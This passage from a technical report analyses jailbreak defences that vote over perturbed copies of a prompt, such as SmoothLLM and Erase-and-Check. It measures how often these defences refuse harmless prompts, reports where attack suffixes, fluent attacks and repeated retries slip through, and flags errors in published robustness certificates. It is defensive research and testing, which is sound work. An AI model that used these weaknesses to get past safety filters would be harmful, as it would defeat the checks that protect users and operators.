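| Single copy, no vote | 30% | 15% | 30% | 15% |
| 1 of 5 (veto) | 0.2% | 55.6% | 20.0% | 32.4% |
| 2 of 5 | 3.1% | 16.5% | 20.1% | 12.5% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16.3% | 2.7% | 21.3% | 10.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 47.2% | 0.2% | 29.7% | 10.0% |
| 5 of 5 | 83.2% | under 0.01% | 59.0% | 10.0% |

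With equal rates, requiring two refusals cuts harmful answers to about a tenth of the single-copy rate and barely changes false refusals. With mixed rates, switching from a majority to a veto lowers the harmful-answer rate by only 1.3 points and raises the false-refusal rate by 22 points. If the same prompts always failed, every rule in the table would give 30% harmful answers and 15% false refusals, because all five copies of a prompt would get the same label.

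More copies help most when the voting threshold separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the equal-rates example, the model refuses 70% of harmful copies and 15% of harmless ones, so with any threshold between those shares, adding copies brings both error rates closer to zero. With 20 copies and a rule that needs eight refusals, the model answers 0.13% of harmful prompts and refuses 0.6% of harmless ones. A veto, which needs only one refusal, doesn't improve in this way because each extra copy is another chance to refuse a harmless prompt. With 20 copies, it would refuse 96% of harmless prompts.

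An operator can choose the voting threshold by measuring how often the model refuses perturbed copies of each prompt. If the model refuses some harmless prompts more often than some harmful ones, no threshold will lead it to refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one, however many copies the defence uses.

### Two copies amount to a veto

SmoothLLM answers only if more than half of the replies are answers, so a tie leads to a refusal. Robey and colleagues' public code applies this rule, as does a separate implementation in the jailbreak-testing library PandaGuard (*Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.smoothllm*). With two copies, a single refusal is therefore enough to make SmoothLLM refuse.

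This matters for the claim that SmoothLLM gains a lot from "one extra query". With two copies and 10% of the characters edited, Robey and colleagues report these success rates for the suffix attack:

| Model | No defence | Insert | Swap | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

The undefended model received one unedited prompt and the defended one received two edited copies, so the comparison combines the effects of the edits and the veto. If one edited copy of prompt x fails with probability p(x), the veto fails with probability p(x)². The average of p(x)² lies between the square of the average of p(x) and the average itself, so the 13.9% failure rate for swaps on Vicuna implies that a single edited copy would have failed between 13.9% and 37.3% of the time. Most of the fall from 98.0% came from editing the prompt,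 and the second copy contributed at most 23 points. For Llama 2, a single edited copy would have failed between 3.1% and 17.6% of the time.

The tie rule also makes even and odd numbers of copies hard to compare. In the equal-rates example, two copies let through 9% of harmful prompts, but three let through 21.6%, because one refusal is no longer enough to block the answer. False refusals fall from 27.8% to 6.1%. A fourth copy lowers harmful answers to 8.4% and raises false refusals to 11.0%. The main SmoothLLM sweep used 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 copies, so ties favoured refusal at every setting. An operator who switches from ten copies to nine should expect more harmful answers, even though nine copies need almost as much compute.

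### Checking the unedited prompt first

RA-LLM, the defence that drops random parts of the prompt, adds a condition to the vote. In *Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (2023), the defence first checks the model's reply to the original prompt and rejects the prompt if the model refuses. If the model answers, its replies to most of the randomly shortened copies must also show no sign of refusal. A threshold sets how many refusals among the copies the defence tolerates.

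Checking the model's reply to the unedited prompt protects against edits that weaken a refusal. In the previous section's example, a nine-copy majority vote failed on a plain harmful request 0.09% of the time, compared with 0.02% without any defence. If a refusal of the unedited prompt overrides the vote, and the defence returns the same reply it checked, a harmful answer gets through only if both the original reply and the vote fail. The failure rate therefore cannot exceed the undefended 0.02%.

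Checking first whether the model refuses the original prompt adds little against a successful attack, because the model answers that prompt nearly every time and the perturbed copies have to stop the attack. On harmless prompts, the check preserves every false refusal of the original, whereas a plain majority vote could overrule some of them if the model refuses the prompt only occasionally. But the check can save money, since a refusal of the original prompt ends the process after one call.

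### Rules that abstain

Instead of answering or refusing, a defence can abstain when the copies disagree and pass the prompt to a person or a guard model. With five copies, a rule that abstains on every three-to-two split would send 58% of attempts for review on a prompt with p(x) = 0.6. On a prompt with p(x) = 0.95 it would send only 2%, because at least four of the copies almost always give the harmful answer. Abstention therefore helps with prompts near the threshold but does little about the most consistent failures.

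*Unanimously Wrong* (2026) studied groups of language models that discuss medical questions until they agree. The level of agreement at the end was barely better than guessing at distinguishing right from wrong conclusions, with a score of 0.512, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is partly because the procedure stops as soon as the models agree, so the final vote is unanimous on every question that converges. A score based on how the agreement formed did better, at 0.696. By contrast, copies in a perturb-and-vote defence don't see one another's replies, so their split does carry information about p(x), though not about whether the model is right to answer.

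Consensus sampling is a more elaborate rule for abstaining. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed it for a group of k different models, of which at least s are safe, although nobody knows which. In each round the algorithm picks a model at random and samples a reply. It then works out how probable that reply is under every model, and accepts it with probability

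(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If no reply passes within R rounds, the algorithm abstains. Suppose one of three models gives a dangerous reply a probability of 0.3 and the other two each give it 0.001. With s = 2, the acceptance probability is 0.001 / 0.1007, or about 1%. The algorithm then returns that reply in any one round with probability 0.001, the same probability that each of the two safer models gives it.

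Kalai and colleagues prove that the probability of their algorithm returning an unsafe reply is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, where R is the number of rounds. More rounds make abstention rarer but loosen this bound. How often the algorithm abstains depends on overlap, meaning how much probability the safe models place on the same replies. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most 0.9^R, or 35% after ten rounds. For long free text, overlap can shrink exponentially with reply length, so the algorithm could almost always abstain. When the models choose between two labels, overlap is the same as agreement.

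The guarantee transfers poorly to copies of one prompt. If each copy takes the place of a model, a jailbreak with p(x) = 0.95 makes every copy unsafe and the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks also work on many different models at once. They consider the method better suited to backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker would have to plant in several models. The bound also covers only one call, so risk accumulates when a user retries. The algorithm needs the probability of each complete reply, whereas an ordinary refusal vote needs only the text.

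*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes what happens after the last round. Its algorithm stores the rejected replies and flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of those with the highest acceptance scores. Users get an answer more often, but some of those answers had failed the acceptance test. An operator who wants uncertain prompts to end in a refusal would not want this fallback.

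### Which reply the user receives

SmoothLLM returns a random reply from the winning side of the vote, so when refusals win, the user can still receive a harmful answer that the grader mislabeled as a refusal. If the grader labels seven of ten replies as refusals and one of the seven is harmful, the user gets that answer one time in seven. Returning a fixed refusal message whenever refusals win removes this risk.

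The grader in the public code makes such mistakes likely. It labels a reply a refusal if any phrase on its list appears anywhere in the text, and the list includes "As an" and "Hello!". A harmful answer that contains "As an example" therefore counts as a refusal, and so does a harmless email draft that opens with "Hello!". Under SmoothLLM's rule, the user who asked for the email still receives a usable draft, because the rule returns a reply from the majority. A fixed refusal message would turn the same labelling error into a false refusal, so an operator who adopts one also needs a better grader.

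The voting rule needs to cover missing replies. PandaGuard replaces a missing reply with empty text. A grader that looks for refusal phrases finds none in an empty reply and counts it as an answer, so a few failed calls could tip the vote toward answering. Repeating a failed call or counting it as a refusal is safer.

The SmoothLLM variant that answers from the original prompt draws ten copies and sets γ to 9/10, so the vote comes out as "jailbroken" only if the grader flags all ten replies. In every other case, according to both the main text and the appendix, the defence answers the original prompt, even when nine of the ten copies got a refusal.

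The published results don't fit that rule. Under it, the variant would return a flagged reply if all ten copies failed and otherwise send the original prompt to the undefended model. A fluent attack succeeded on 82% of prompts against undefended Vicuna, so it should succeed at least about 82% of the time against the variant, but Robey and colleagues report 43%. On GPT-3.5, the attack's success rate fell from 76% to 10%.

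Reversing the order would explain those rates. If the defence answered the original prompt only when all ten copies got an answer, the rule would be a veto, and attacks should succeed about as often as under the standard majority (47% on Vicuna and 12% on GPT-3.5) or less often. But if the model refused just 2% of the copies of a harmless prompt, a ten-copy veto would refuse the user 18% of the time. That is hard to reconcile with the reported instruction accuracy, which matched the undefended model's at every edit rate. The public code doesn't settle the question, because it contains only the standard majority rule and the random choice of reply. An operator who builds this variant should test it on attacked prompts where the model refuses some copies and answers others.

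The rule that Lin and colleagues published for DR-Smoothing also has a gap. It returns the model's reply to G, which elsewhere in the paper stands for the plain harmful request before the attack is added. A deployed defence receives only the attacked prompt, so it would have to answer that instead. This is a good reason to grade the final reply as well, since the vote covers only the edited copies.

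Returning a reply from the majority can also produce more harmful answers if the model refuses the original prompt more reliably than the copies. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a four-copy defence with 10% swaps on Llama 2, using 100 prompts that an attack had prepared against that defence. The undefended model gave harmful answers to 42% of them and the defended one to 53%. Only the defended model failed on 23 prompts, and only the undefended one failed on 12. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but there is a plausible mechanism. If the edits stop the model from refusing most of the copies, the defence discards the remaining refusals and returns one of the harmful answers. Refusing whenever the model refuses the unedited prompt would prevent this.

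### How many copies, and how many tries

To push a majority vote's failure rate below 1%, a defence needs five copies if p(x) is 0.1, 13 if it is 0.2, 31 if it is 0.3 and roughly 130 if it is 0.4. A perturbation that lowers p(x) from 0.3 to 0.2 therefore cuts the number of calls by more than half.

Extra copies also slow an attacker who retries. If p(x) = 0.1 and one copy decides, 50 tries at the same prompt succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. A majority over 11 copies fails only 0.03% of the time, so 50 tries succeed with probability 1.5%. This table gives the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 tries, with new copies drawn for each try:

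| p(x) | 1 copy | 5 copies | 11 copies | 51 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 63.6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 34.9% | 1.5% | under 0.01% |
| 0.3 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98.3% | 6.6% |
| 0.6 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

At p(x) = 0.3, an 11-copy majority cuts the failure rate of a single try from 30% to 7.8%, but does little to stop an attacker who can make 50 tries. Large votes are most useful against such an attacker, whose chance of succeeding at least once falls to 6.6% with 51 copies. An operator who limits how often a user can resend a prompt could use fewer copies.

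Storing the verdict for each prompt protects against exact repeats with less compute. If the defence reuses its first decision whenever the same text arrives, 50 identical tries give the attacker only one chance. But if that first decision happens to let a harmful answer through, the mistake becomes permanent, and the attacker can get a new decision by changing a single character.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a real rewording, because it has its own p(x). Suppose one rewording in 20 has a p(x) above the threshold. An attacker who tries 50 independent rewordings then has a 92% chance of finding at least one, however many copies the defence uses. Only a different perturbation, a stricter threshold or a separate check can reduce the share of rewordings that work.

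Published sweeps overstate how well any one setting works. For some of their main charts, Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM with five edit rates and six numbers of copies, then plotted the best result. Choosing the best of 30 combinations on the test prompts favours settings that happened to do well on those prompts. An operator should choose the settings on one set of prompts and measure them on another.

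### What extra copies cost

Ten copies take ten model calls, but the waiting time depends on whether the calls run in parallel. Robey and colleagues processed the copies as a batch, and their running time rose slowly as the number of copies increased. Lin and colleagues, whose defence also repairs each copy, report running times that grew nearly in proportion to the number of copies.

| Defence and model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 10 copies |
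|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM with swaps, Vicuna | – | 3.66 s | 4.21 s |
| SmoothLLM with swaps, Llama 2 | – | 3.30 s | 4.36 s |
| DR-Smoothing | 0.7 s | 1.6 s | 7.7 s |

Batching shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, and an operator who pays per token still pays for ten prompts and ten replies. The gain from the extra calls can be small. With 5% of the text edited, DR-Smoothing reduced a suffix attack's success rate from 49.4% to 0.5–1.0% with two copies and 0–0.8% with ten, depending on the type of edit. The two-copy result benefits from the veto, though, so its low attack rate may come with more false refusals.

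A defence that makes its calls one at a time can save computation without changing the outcome by stopping once the result is certain. An 11-copy majority vote can stop as soon as six replies agree, which takes about 6.7 calls on average when p(x) is 0.1. A veto can stop at the first refusal. Sequential calls take longer than a batch, so the operator has to choose between less waiting and less computation. If the final answer comes from the original prompt, the defence can also save computation by making the voting replies only long enough to grade.

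Robey and colleagues argue that attacking takes much more work than defending, since the suffix attack uses about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix and the defence uses at most about 20 to handle a prompt. However, the attacker makes those queries once for each suffix, while the operator runs the copies on every prompt, including those from harmless users. Other attacks also take far less work. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested one in which a language model rewrites its own requests, and it evaluated a median of only 24 candidate prompts for each harmful behaviour.

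Extra copies can also improve results for harmless users. On the test of everyday physical reasoning, with 5% of the characters swapped, SmoothLLM's accuracy rose from 55.1% with two copies to 64.3% with 20 on Llama 2, and from 58.8% to 66.1% on Vicuna. Robey and colleagues attribute the rise to a better estimate of the majority. The two-copy veto may also have produced more stray refusals. Accuracy on the OpenBookQA science quiz didn't rise with the number of copies.

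### Measured false refusals

Few tests of perturb-and-vote report false refusals directly. Alotaibi and Ahmed counted them for their four-copy defence on Vicuna. They used two sets of harmless prompts, 100 written as counterparts to harmful requests and 400 from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

| Harmless prompts | Undefended | Four-copy vote | 95% interval for the vote |
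|---|---|---|---|
| Matched set (100) | 8% | 20% | 13% to 29% |
| OR-Bench (400) | 16% | 31% | 26% to 35% |

The vote roughly doubled false refusals on both sets. The edits must have caused most of the increase. Alotaibi and Ahmed had the model always pick its most likely next word, so four unedited copies would nearly always have produced the same reply, and voting over them would have changed almost nothing. The edits turned some answers into refusals on enough copies to win the vote. When the number of copies is even, the number of refusals needed depends on how the rule treats ties. With four copies, a rule that refuses on ties needs only two refusals.

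In the same study, a fluent attack rewritten for each target succeeded 74% of the time against the undefended model and 65% against the vote. On the 100 prompts prepared against the undefended model, the vote lowered the success rate from 76% to 54%. The operator would therefore gain 9 to 22 points on attacked prompts and lose 12 to 15 on these harmless ones. Both harmless sets consist of prompts that look suspicious, so ordinary users would probably see fewer refusals. But most services receive far more harmless prompts than attacks, so even a small rise in false refusals could affect more people than the defence protects.

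## What a robustness certificate for text proves

A robustness certificate gives a guarantee about every attack within a stated limit, provided its assumptions hold, whereas a test covers only the attacks that someone tried. The mathematics comes from image recognition, where an attack's size is a distance between pixel values. For text, the size is the number of changed words or characters, and certificates for refusals also need assumptions about how jailbreaks behave.

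### Certifying a vote over noisy images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an image can change before the vote over its noisy versions could flip. They add random Gaussian noise of strength σ to every pixel. Suppose there are two labels, and the base classifier f gives the label "cat" to a share p of the noisy versions, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier g then returns "cat" for every image within a distance

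R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, the radius R is 0.64 if p is 0.9 and 1.16 if p is 0.99. A distance of 1 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each.

The proof is based on the worst classifier consistent with p. Shifting the image also shifts the cloud of noisy versions around it, but the old and new clouds overlap. The "cat" share falls most if f gives that label only to the points farthest in the direction opposite the shift. Even then, after a shift of length d the share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than R. The proof uses only p, so it works for a network of any size. No larger radius can be proved without more information about f.

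Since nobody can compute p exactly, Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure draws 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new ones to measure that label's share. It replaces p with a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the radius. Otherwise it abstains.

If all n copies agree, the bound is 0.001^(1/n). For 100 copies this is 0.933, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. Using 100,000 copies increases the radius only to 3.8σ. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, certifying one image took 110 seconds. With the best noise level for each radius, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and on 12% at a radius of 3.

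The guarantee applies to g, whose label depends on the share of votes over an unlimited number of copies. A change just inside the radius could bring the share of correct votes down to 51%. A vote over nine copies would then be wrong 48% of the time, even though g's label would still be correct.

### Votes that an attacker cannot reach

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, adapted the method to classifiers that sort news by topic or reviews by sentiment. Their defence, RanMASK, hides a random share of the words in each copy and takes a vote over the labels. An attacker may replace up to d words with any synonyms or misspellings. If the mask hides every replaced word, the copy is the same as it would have been without the attack, so its vote can't change.

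If a text has h words and each copy keeps s of them, the probability that a copy keeps at least one changed word is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, s) / C(h, s).

Let p_c be the share of votes for label c on the original text. After the attack, the share is at least p_c − βΔ, where Δ is the share of copies that keep at least one of the positions the attacker changed, and β is the probability of label c among those copies. This difference is the share of copies that vote for c and contain none of the changed words. RanMASK replaces p_c with a lower confidence bound and certifies the label if the difference is still above one half.

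When 90% of a 40-word text is masked, each copy keeps four words. If an attacker changes five words of the text, 57% of the copies contain none of them, and the label is guaranteed not to change as long as nearly all copies of the original text vote for it. If the attacker changes seven, only 45% of the copies are unaffected, and no certificate is possible however confident the classifier is. With half the words masked, a single changed word appears in half the copies, which is enough to rule out a certificate.

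Strong certificates require heavy masking. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News, a collection of short news texts. With 60% of the words masked, accuracy was 95.7% and the median certificate covered two changed words. With 90% masked, accuracy was 91.1% and the median certificate covered five. A model can sort news by topic from a tenth of the words, but it usually can't answer a request from so few.

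The value of β is a weak point, because it depends on which words the attacker chooses. *MaskPure* follows RanMASK in approximating β by p_c. An attacker is likely to target the words that matter most, and copies that keep those words probably vote for c more often than average, so the approximation can overstate the certificate. Setting β to 1 is always safe. If 92% of copies vote for c in the five-word example, the approximation leaves 52.7% of the votes that the attacker can't change, and the label is certified. Setting β to 1 leaves only 49.3%, which is too few to certify it.

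RanMASK covers replaced words, so its certificate doesn't apply to a jailbreak suffix, which is added text. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) certifies against insertions, deletions and replacements together. It makes copies of a sequence, deletes each element of each copy with probability δ, and takes a vote over the shortened copies. If an attacker inserts r elements, all of them disappear from a copy with probability δ^r, so a label that had a share μ of the votes before the attack keeps at least μ · δ^r.

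Huang and colleagues tested the method on malware detection, where the elements are the bytes of a program file. It reached a certified accuracy of 91% against any 128 edits, using about 1,000 queries per file. Even if every copy voted the same way, certifying 128 edits by simple majority would require deleting at least 99.46% of the bytes. A million-byte program would still have about 5,400 bytes left, and Huang and colleagues trained their classifier on such fragments.

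Prompts are far too short for this kind of certificate. In the SmoothLLM experiments on Llama 2, the attacked prompts averaged a 73-character request and a 95-character suffix. To certify that the vote would refuse the request no matter which 95 characters someone inserted, RS-Del would have to delete at least 99.3% of the characters, leaving on average half a character of the request. Working with tokens instead helps little, because a certificate against 20 inserted tokens would require deleting 96.6% of the prompt's tokens.

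SmoothLLM usually changes far too few characters for a certificate of this kind. When it replaces 10% of the characters, any one character that an attacker changes remains in about 90% of the copies, so the attacker can influence at least that share of the votes.

*RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank search results, where an attacker edits a document to move it up the list. It relies on the same idea, that a heavily masked copy is unlikely to contain all the altered words.

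### A certificate for the wrong answer

These methods certify whichever label wins the vote, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues could report certified accuracy only because their test images came with correct labels, which let them exclude certificates for wrong predictions. A deployed defence has no correct labels to check against, so it cannot exclude them.

Suppose a refusal vote uses RS-Del's deletions with δ = 0.9, and 95% of the copies of a jailbreak prompt get harmful answers. The formula certifies that adding up to six characters to the prompt will not turn the harmful answer into a refusal. A useful certificate for refusals has to start from a harmful request that the vote is known to refuse, and cover the text an attacker might add to it.

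The number of inserted characters a certificate covers depends on the voting threshold. Huang and colleagues let the threshold differ between labels, because malware authors have a reason to disguise malicious files but little reason to make harmless ones look malicious. Attackers have similar incentives with prompts. If the model refuses 95% of the copies of a plain harmful request and δ is 0.9, a simple majority vote certifies the refusal against six inserted characters. Lowering the threshold so that the system refuses when at least 20% of the copies are refused certifies it against 14, but causes more false refusals.

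### SmoothLLM's k-unstable suffixes

Robey and colleagues avoid the need for heavy noise by assuming that attacks are brittle. They call a suffix k-unstable if the attack fails when at least k of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. Under this assumption, whether the attack works on a perturbed copy of the prompt depends only on how many of the suffix's characters changed.

Suppose the prompt has m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and a swap redraws M = ⌊qm⌋ positions. The number of redrawn positions in the suffix, i, follows a hypergeometric distribution, as when drawing balls of two colours from an urn without putting them back. The probability that a copy resists the attack is then

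α = Σ [C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] · B(i), summed over i from k to the smaller of M and m_S,

where B(i) is the probability that at least k of the i redrawn characters really change. With SmoothLLM's 100-character alphabet, each does so with probability 0.99. The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies resist, so putting α into the binomial formula gives its success rate.

Robey and colleagues print the formula for α with C(M, i) in place of C(m_S, i), and Pratap and colleagues repeat it. This must be a slip, because for the average Llama 2 prompt with q at 10%, the printed terms sum to 0.00002 over all possible values of i, when probabilities should sum to 1. An operator who coded the printed version would conclude that the defence almost never works.

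The corrected formula gives these results for the same average prompt, with 168 characters and a 95-character suffix:

| Changes needed to break the suffix, k | One copy resists, q = 5% | Ten-copy vote succeeds, q = 5% | One copy resists, q = 10% | Ten-copy vote succeeds, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 49.9% | 62% | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 78.0% | 99.0% |

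With k = 5 and q = 5%, a copy resists almost exactly half the time, and the vote results in a refusal 62% of the time only because ties count as refusals. With k = 8 and q = 5%, a single copy has a 0.8% chance of resisting, and voting reduces that chance to effectively zero. The theorem guarantees success in one cell of the table and failure in another, and the operator can't tell which cell applies without knowing k.

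### Allowing some edited suffixes to work

Real suffixes don't have a sharp breaking point. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, built attacks from 500 harmful prompts and changed more and more characters in them. The success rate declined gradually, roughly as an exponential curve that levels off above zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2 with swaps, they fitted

success rate after i changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376i) + 0.013.

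They therefore relax the assumption. A suffix is (k, ε)-unstable if copies with at least k changed characters get a harmful answer with probability at most ε. The probability that a copy resists is then at least

α ≥ (1 − ε) · (probability that at least k edits land in the suffix).

The second factor is the hypergeometric sum. Kumarappan and Mehrotra print it with the correct C(m_S, i) but leave out the small chance that a redrawn character stays the same.

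In the worked example, an organisation wants Llama 2 to withstand at least 95% of GCG-style attacks and sets ε at 0.05. According to the fitted curve, the attack success rate drops below 5% after 5.49 character changes, so k is 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and the defence redraws 10% of them, or 24. At least six of the 24 land in the suffix with probability 0.978, so α is at least 0.95 × 0.978 = 0.929.

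Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that ten copies are typically enough to reach the 95% target. By their formula, two are enough, because a tie counts as a success and so only one copy has to resist. Two copies succeed 99.5% of the time, three copies, which avoid ties, 98.6%, and ten copies 99.998%. Their tighter estimate of α, which also counts copies that resist with fewer than six changes, is 0.9496, so a single edited copy would almost meet the target without a vote.

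### From a pooled rate to a guarantee

These high figures depend on applying ε to each suffix separately. The definition does so, but the fitted curve is an average over all 500 prompts. A pooled success rate of 5% could mean that every suffix works on 5% of its edited copies, or that 5% of the suffixes work on every copy. The binomial formula fits only the even spread. This table shows how often the defence succeeds under three patterns that all have a pooled rate of 5%:

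| Copies | Every suffix works on 5% of copies | 5% of suffixes work on every copy | One suffix in 12 works on 60% of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 95% | 94.6% |
| 11 | over 99.9% | 95% | 93.7% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 95% | 91.7% |

If 5% of the suffixes always work, the defense can't succeed more than 95% of the time, however many copies vote. If the failures instead come from suffixes that each work on slightly more than half the copies, adding copies lowers the defense's success rate. A majority vote over many copies can at most double the failure rate, so a pooled failure rate of 5% guarantees a success rate of only about 90%, well short of the 99.998% in the worked example.

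The fitted curves weakly suggest that failures are concentrated in a few prompts. On Llama 2, the attack success rate levels off at 1.3% for swaps and 4.3% for patches, however many characters change. Such a floor would appear if a few prompts got harmful answers regardless of the edits. It could also come from grading errors, and Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that it depends partly on how the jailbreak detector handles each model's replies. Separating these explanations would require testing repeated copies of the same prompts.

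The curve starts at a success rate of only 30.5% with no characters changed, so the average apparently includes suffixes that never worked. If so, the rate among suffixes that did work is about three times as high. After six changes it would be about 14%, compared with the pooled 4.4%, and ε = 0.05 would be too low for the attacks that the certificate is meant to cover.

Estimating ε for each suffix would repair the argument, but each estimate would take many tests. To show with 95% confidence that a suffix works on at most 5% of its sufficiently edited copies, a tester needs 59 such copies with no harmful answers. The result would hold only for that suffix, while the operator needs a guarantee for suffixes that haven't arrived yet.

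Testing the vote itself is simpler. If a tester draws 59 attacked prompts at random from some source, runs the complete defence once on each, and gets no harmful answers, then the defence's success rate on prompts from that source is at least 95%, with 95% confidence. The calculation doesn't use k or ε, and it holds however the failures are spread over prompts. The result doesn't extend to attackers who design new prompts around the defence. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's certificate has a similar limit, because their threat model excludes attackers who adapt their suffixes to the defence's perturbed queries.

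### How strong the votes have to be

Lin and colleagues derive a guarantee for DR-Smoothing that applies to any vote over independently perturbed copies. Using Hoeffding's inequality, they show that the vote fails with probability at most η if a single copy resists with probability

α ≥ ½ + √(ln(1/η) / (2N)).

Lin and colleagues call the bound tight, but the exact binomial sum gives the same guarantee for much weaker copies. This table shows the smallest α that guarantees a success rate of 95%, with ties counting as refusals:

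| Copies | Hoeffding condition | Exact binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | impossible (above 1) | 0.78 |
| 5 | impossible (above 1) | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

An operator who relied on the Hoeffding condition would reject many settings that work. In Kumarappan and Mehrotra's example, the condition requires nine copies where the exact sum requires two. With at most a few dozen copies, the exact sum is just as easy to compute, so there is no reason to use the looser condition.

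Both columns apply to one prompt at a time, and α must be either measured or assumed. Lin and colleagues assume that it grows with the share of text edited, q, at a rate of at least L, so that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq. They call L a Lipschitz constant, but a Lipschitz constant sets a maximum rate of change, and L here sets a minimum. Some prompts may not satisfy the inequality. If an attack works through the meaning of the prompt, light edits may hardly raise α at all. Lin and colleagues also say that the repair step helps because it increases L, but this restates the improvement in the theorem's notation without proving it. The fluent attacks that still get past DR-Smoothing don't contradict the theorem, because it gives no guarantee for prompts whose α is too low.

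Pratap and colleagues ask how many unanimous votes an operator must see to show that the true majority is on the winning side. If all N copies agree, the lower end of a two-sided 95% confidence interval for the winning share is 0.025^(1/N). This is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so the operator needs at least six unanimous votes. With ten copies, the interval stays above one half if one copy votes the other way, but not if two do.

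A one-sided 95% bound, which is enough for this purpose, requires at least five unanimous votes, and the 99.9% confidence that Cohen and colleagues use requires at least ten. Either result establishes only which label would win an unlimited vote on the prompt as written. It doesn't guarantee that the label would stay the same if the prompt were changed, and if the model consistently gives a harmful answer, the certified label is the harmful one.

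### Erase-and-Check

Erase-and-Check gets its guarantee without a majority vote. It refuses a prompt if a safety filter flags any shortened version of it. In its suffix mode, it deletes one token from the end of the prompt, then two, and so on up to d. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. As Pratap and colleagues restate the theorem, the defence therefore refuses attacked requests at least as often as the filter flags the same requests without the suffix. The certified rates for the two filters in the original work are 92% and 99%.

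This certificate does not assume that suffixes are brittle, and it covers suffixes written by someone who knows exactly how the defence works. Pooling does not weaken it, because the argument holds for each request separately. If the filter always misses the same 8% of plain requests, the defence still catches at least 92% of the attacked ones. The guarantee applies only when the attack adds a suffix of limited length to a request that the filter would recognise, and fluent attacks usually have no such suffix.

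Protecting against every short suffix makes the defence refuse more harmless prompts. With d = 20, the filter checks 21 versions of each prompt, and the defence refuses the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless versions and the errors are independent, the defence refuses 19% of harmless prompts. If the filter instead flags either all versions of a harmless prompt or none, the defence refuses only 1%.

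## Testing whether the vote strengthened refusals or hid their failures

Most tests of perturb-and-vote compare one reply from the undefended model with the final output of the defence. The defence both edits the prompt and takes a vote, so this comparison can't show which of the two changed the result. If attack success falls, the edits may have made refusals more likely, or the vote may have overruled failures that were already uncommon. If it rises, the edits may have made refusals less likely, or the vote may have overruled them. Two further measurements on the same prompts separate these effects.

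### Four arms on the same prompts

The test puts every prompt through four arms:

1. Plain single: the model answers the unedited prompt once.
2. Plain vote: the model answers the unedited prompt N times, and the vote decides.
3. Perturbed single: the model answers one perturbed copy.
4. Perturbed vote: the model answers N perturbed copies, and the vote decides, as in the deployed defence.

| Comparison | What the difference isolates |
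|---|---|
| Plain single and plain vote | The effect of voting over the model's own random sampling |
| Plain single and perturbed single | The effect of the edits on an average copy |
| Perturbed single and perturbed vote | The effect of voting once the edits have set p(x) |
| Plain vote and perturbed vote | What the edits add for an operator who would pay for N calls anyway |
| Plain single and perturbed vote | The whole effect of the defence |

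The test takes 2N calls per prompt. The single arms need no extra calls, because the share of harmful answers among the N plain replies estimates the plain single rate, and the share among the N perturbed replies estimates the perturbed single rate. With an odd N, the tie rule doesn't affect the comparison. All four arms need the same sampling temperature, system prompt and grader. At temperature 0, the plain vote nearly always matches the single reply, so the tester can skip the plain vote.

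This invented example uses a mixed set of harmful prompts and a vote over nine edited copies of each. Suffix attacks make up 30% of the set, and editing lowers the rate at which the model fails to refuse them from 95% to 10%. Fluent attacks make up another 30%, and editing raises the failure rate on them from 40% to 60%. The remaining 40% are plain harmful requests, and editing raises the failure rate on those from 1% to 10%.

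| Prompts | Plain single | Plain vote | Perturbed single | Perturbed vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix attacks (30%) | 95% | over 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Fluent attacks (30%) | 40% | 26.7% | 60% | 73.3% |
| Plain requests (40%) | 1% | under 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| All | 40.9% | 38.0% | 25.0% | 22.1% |

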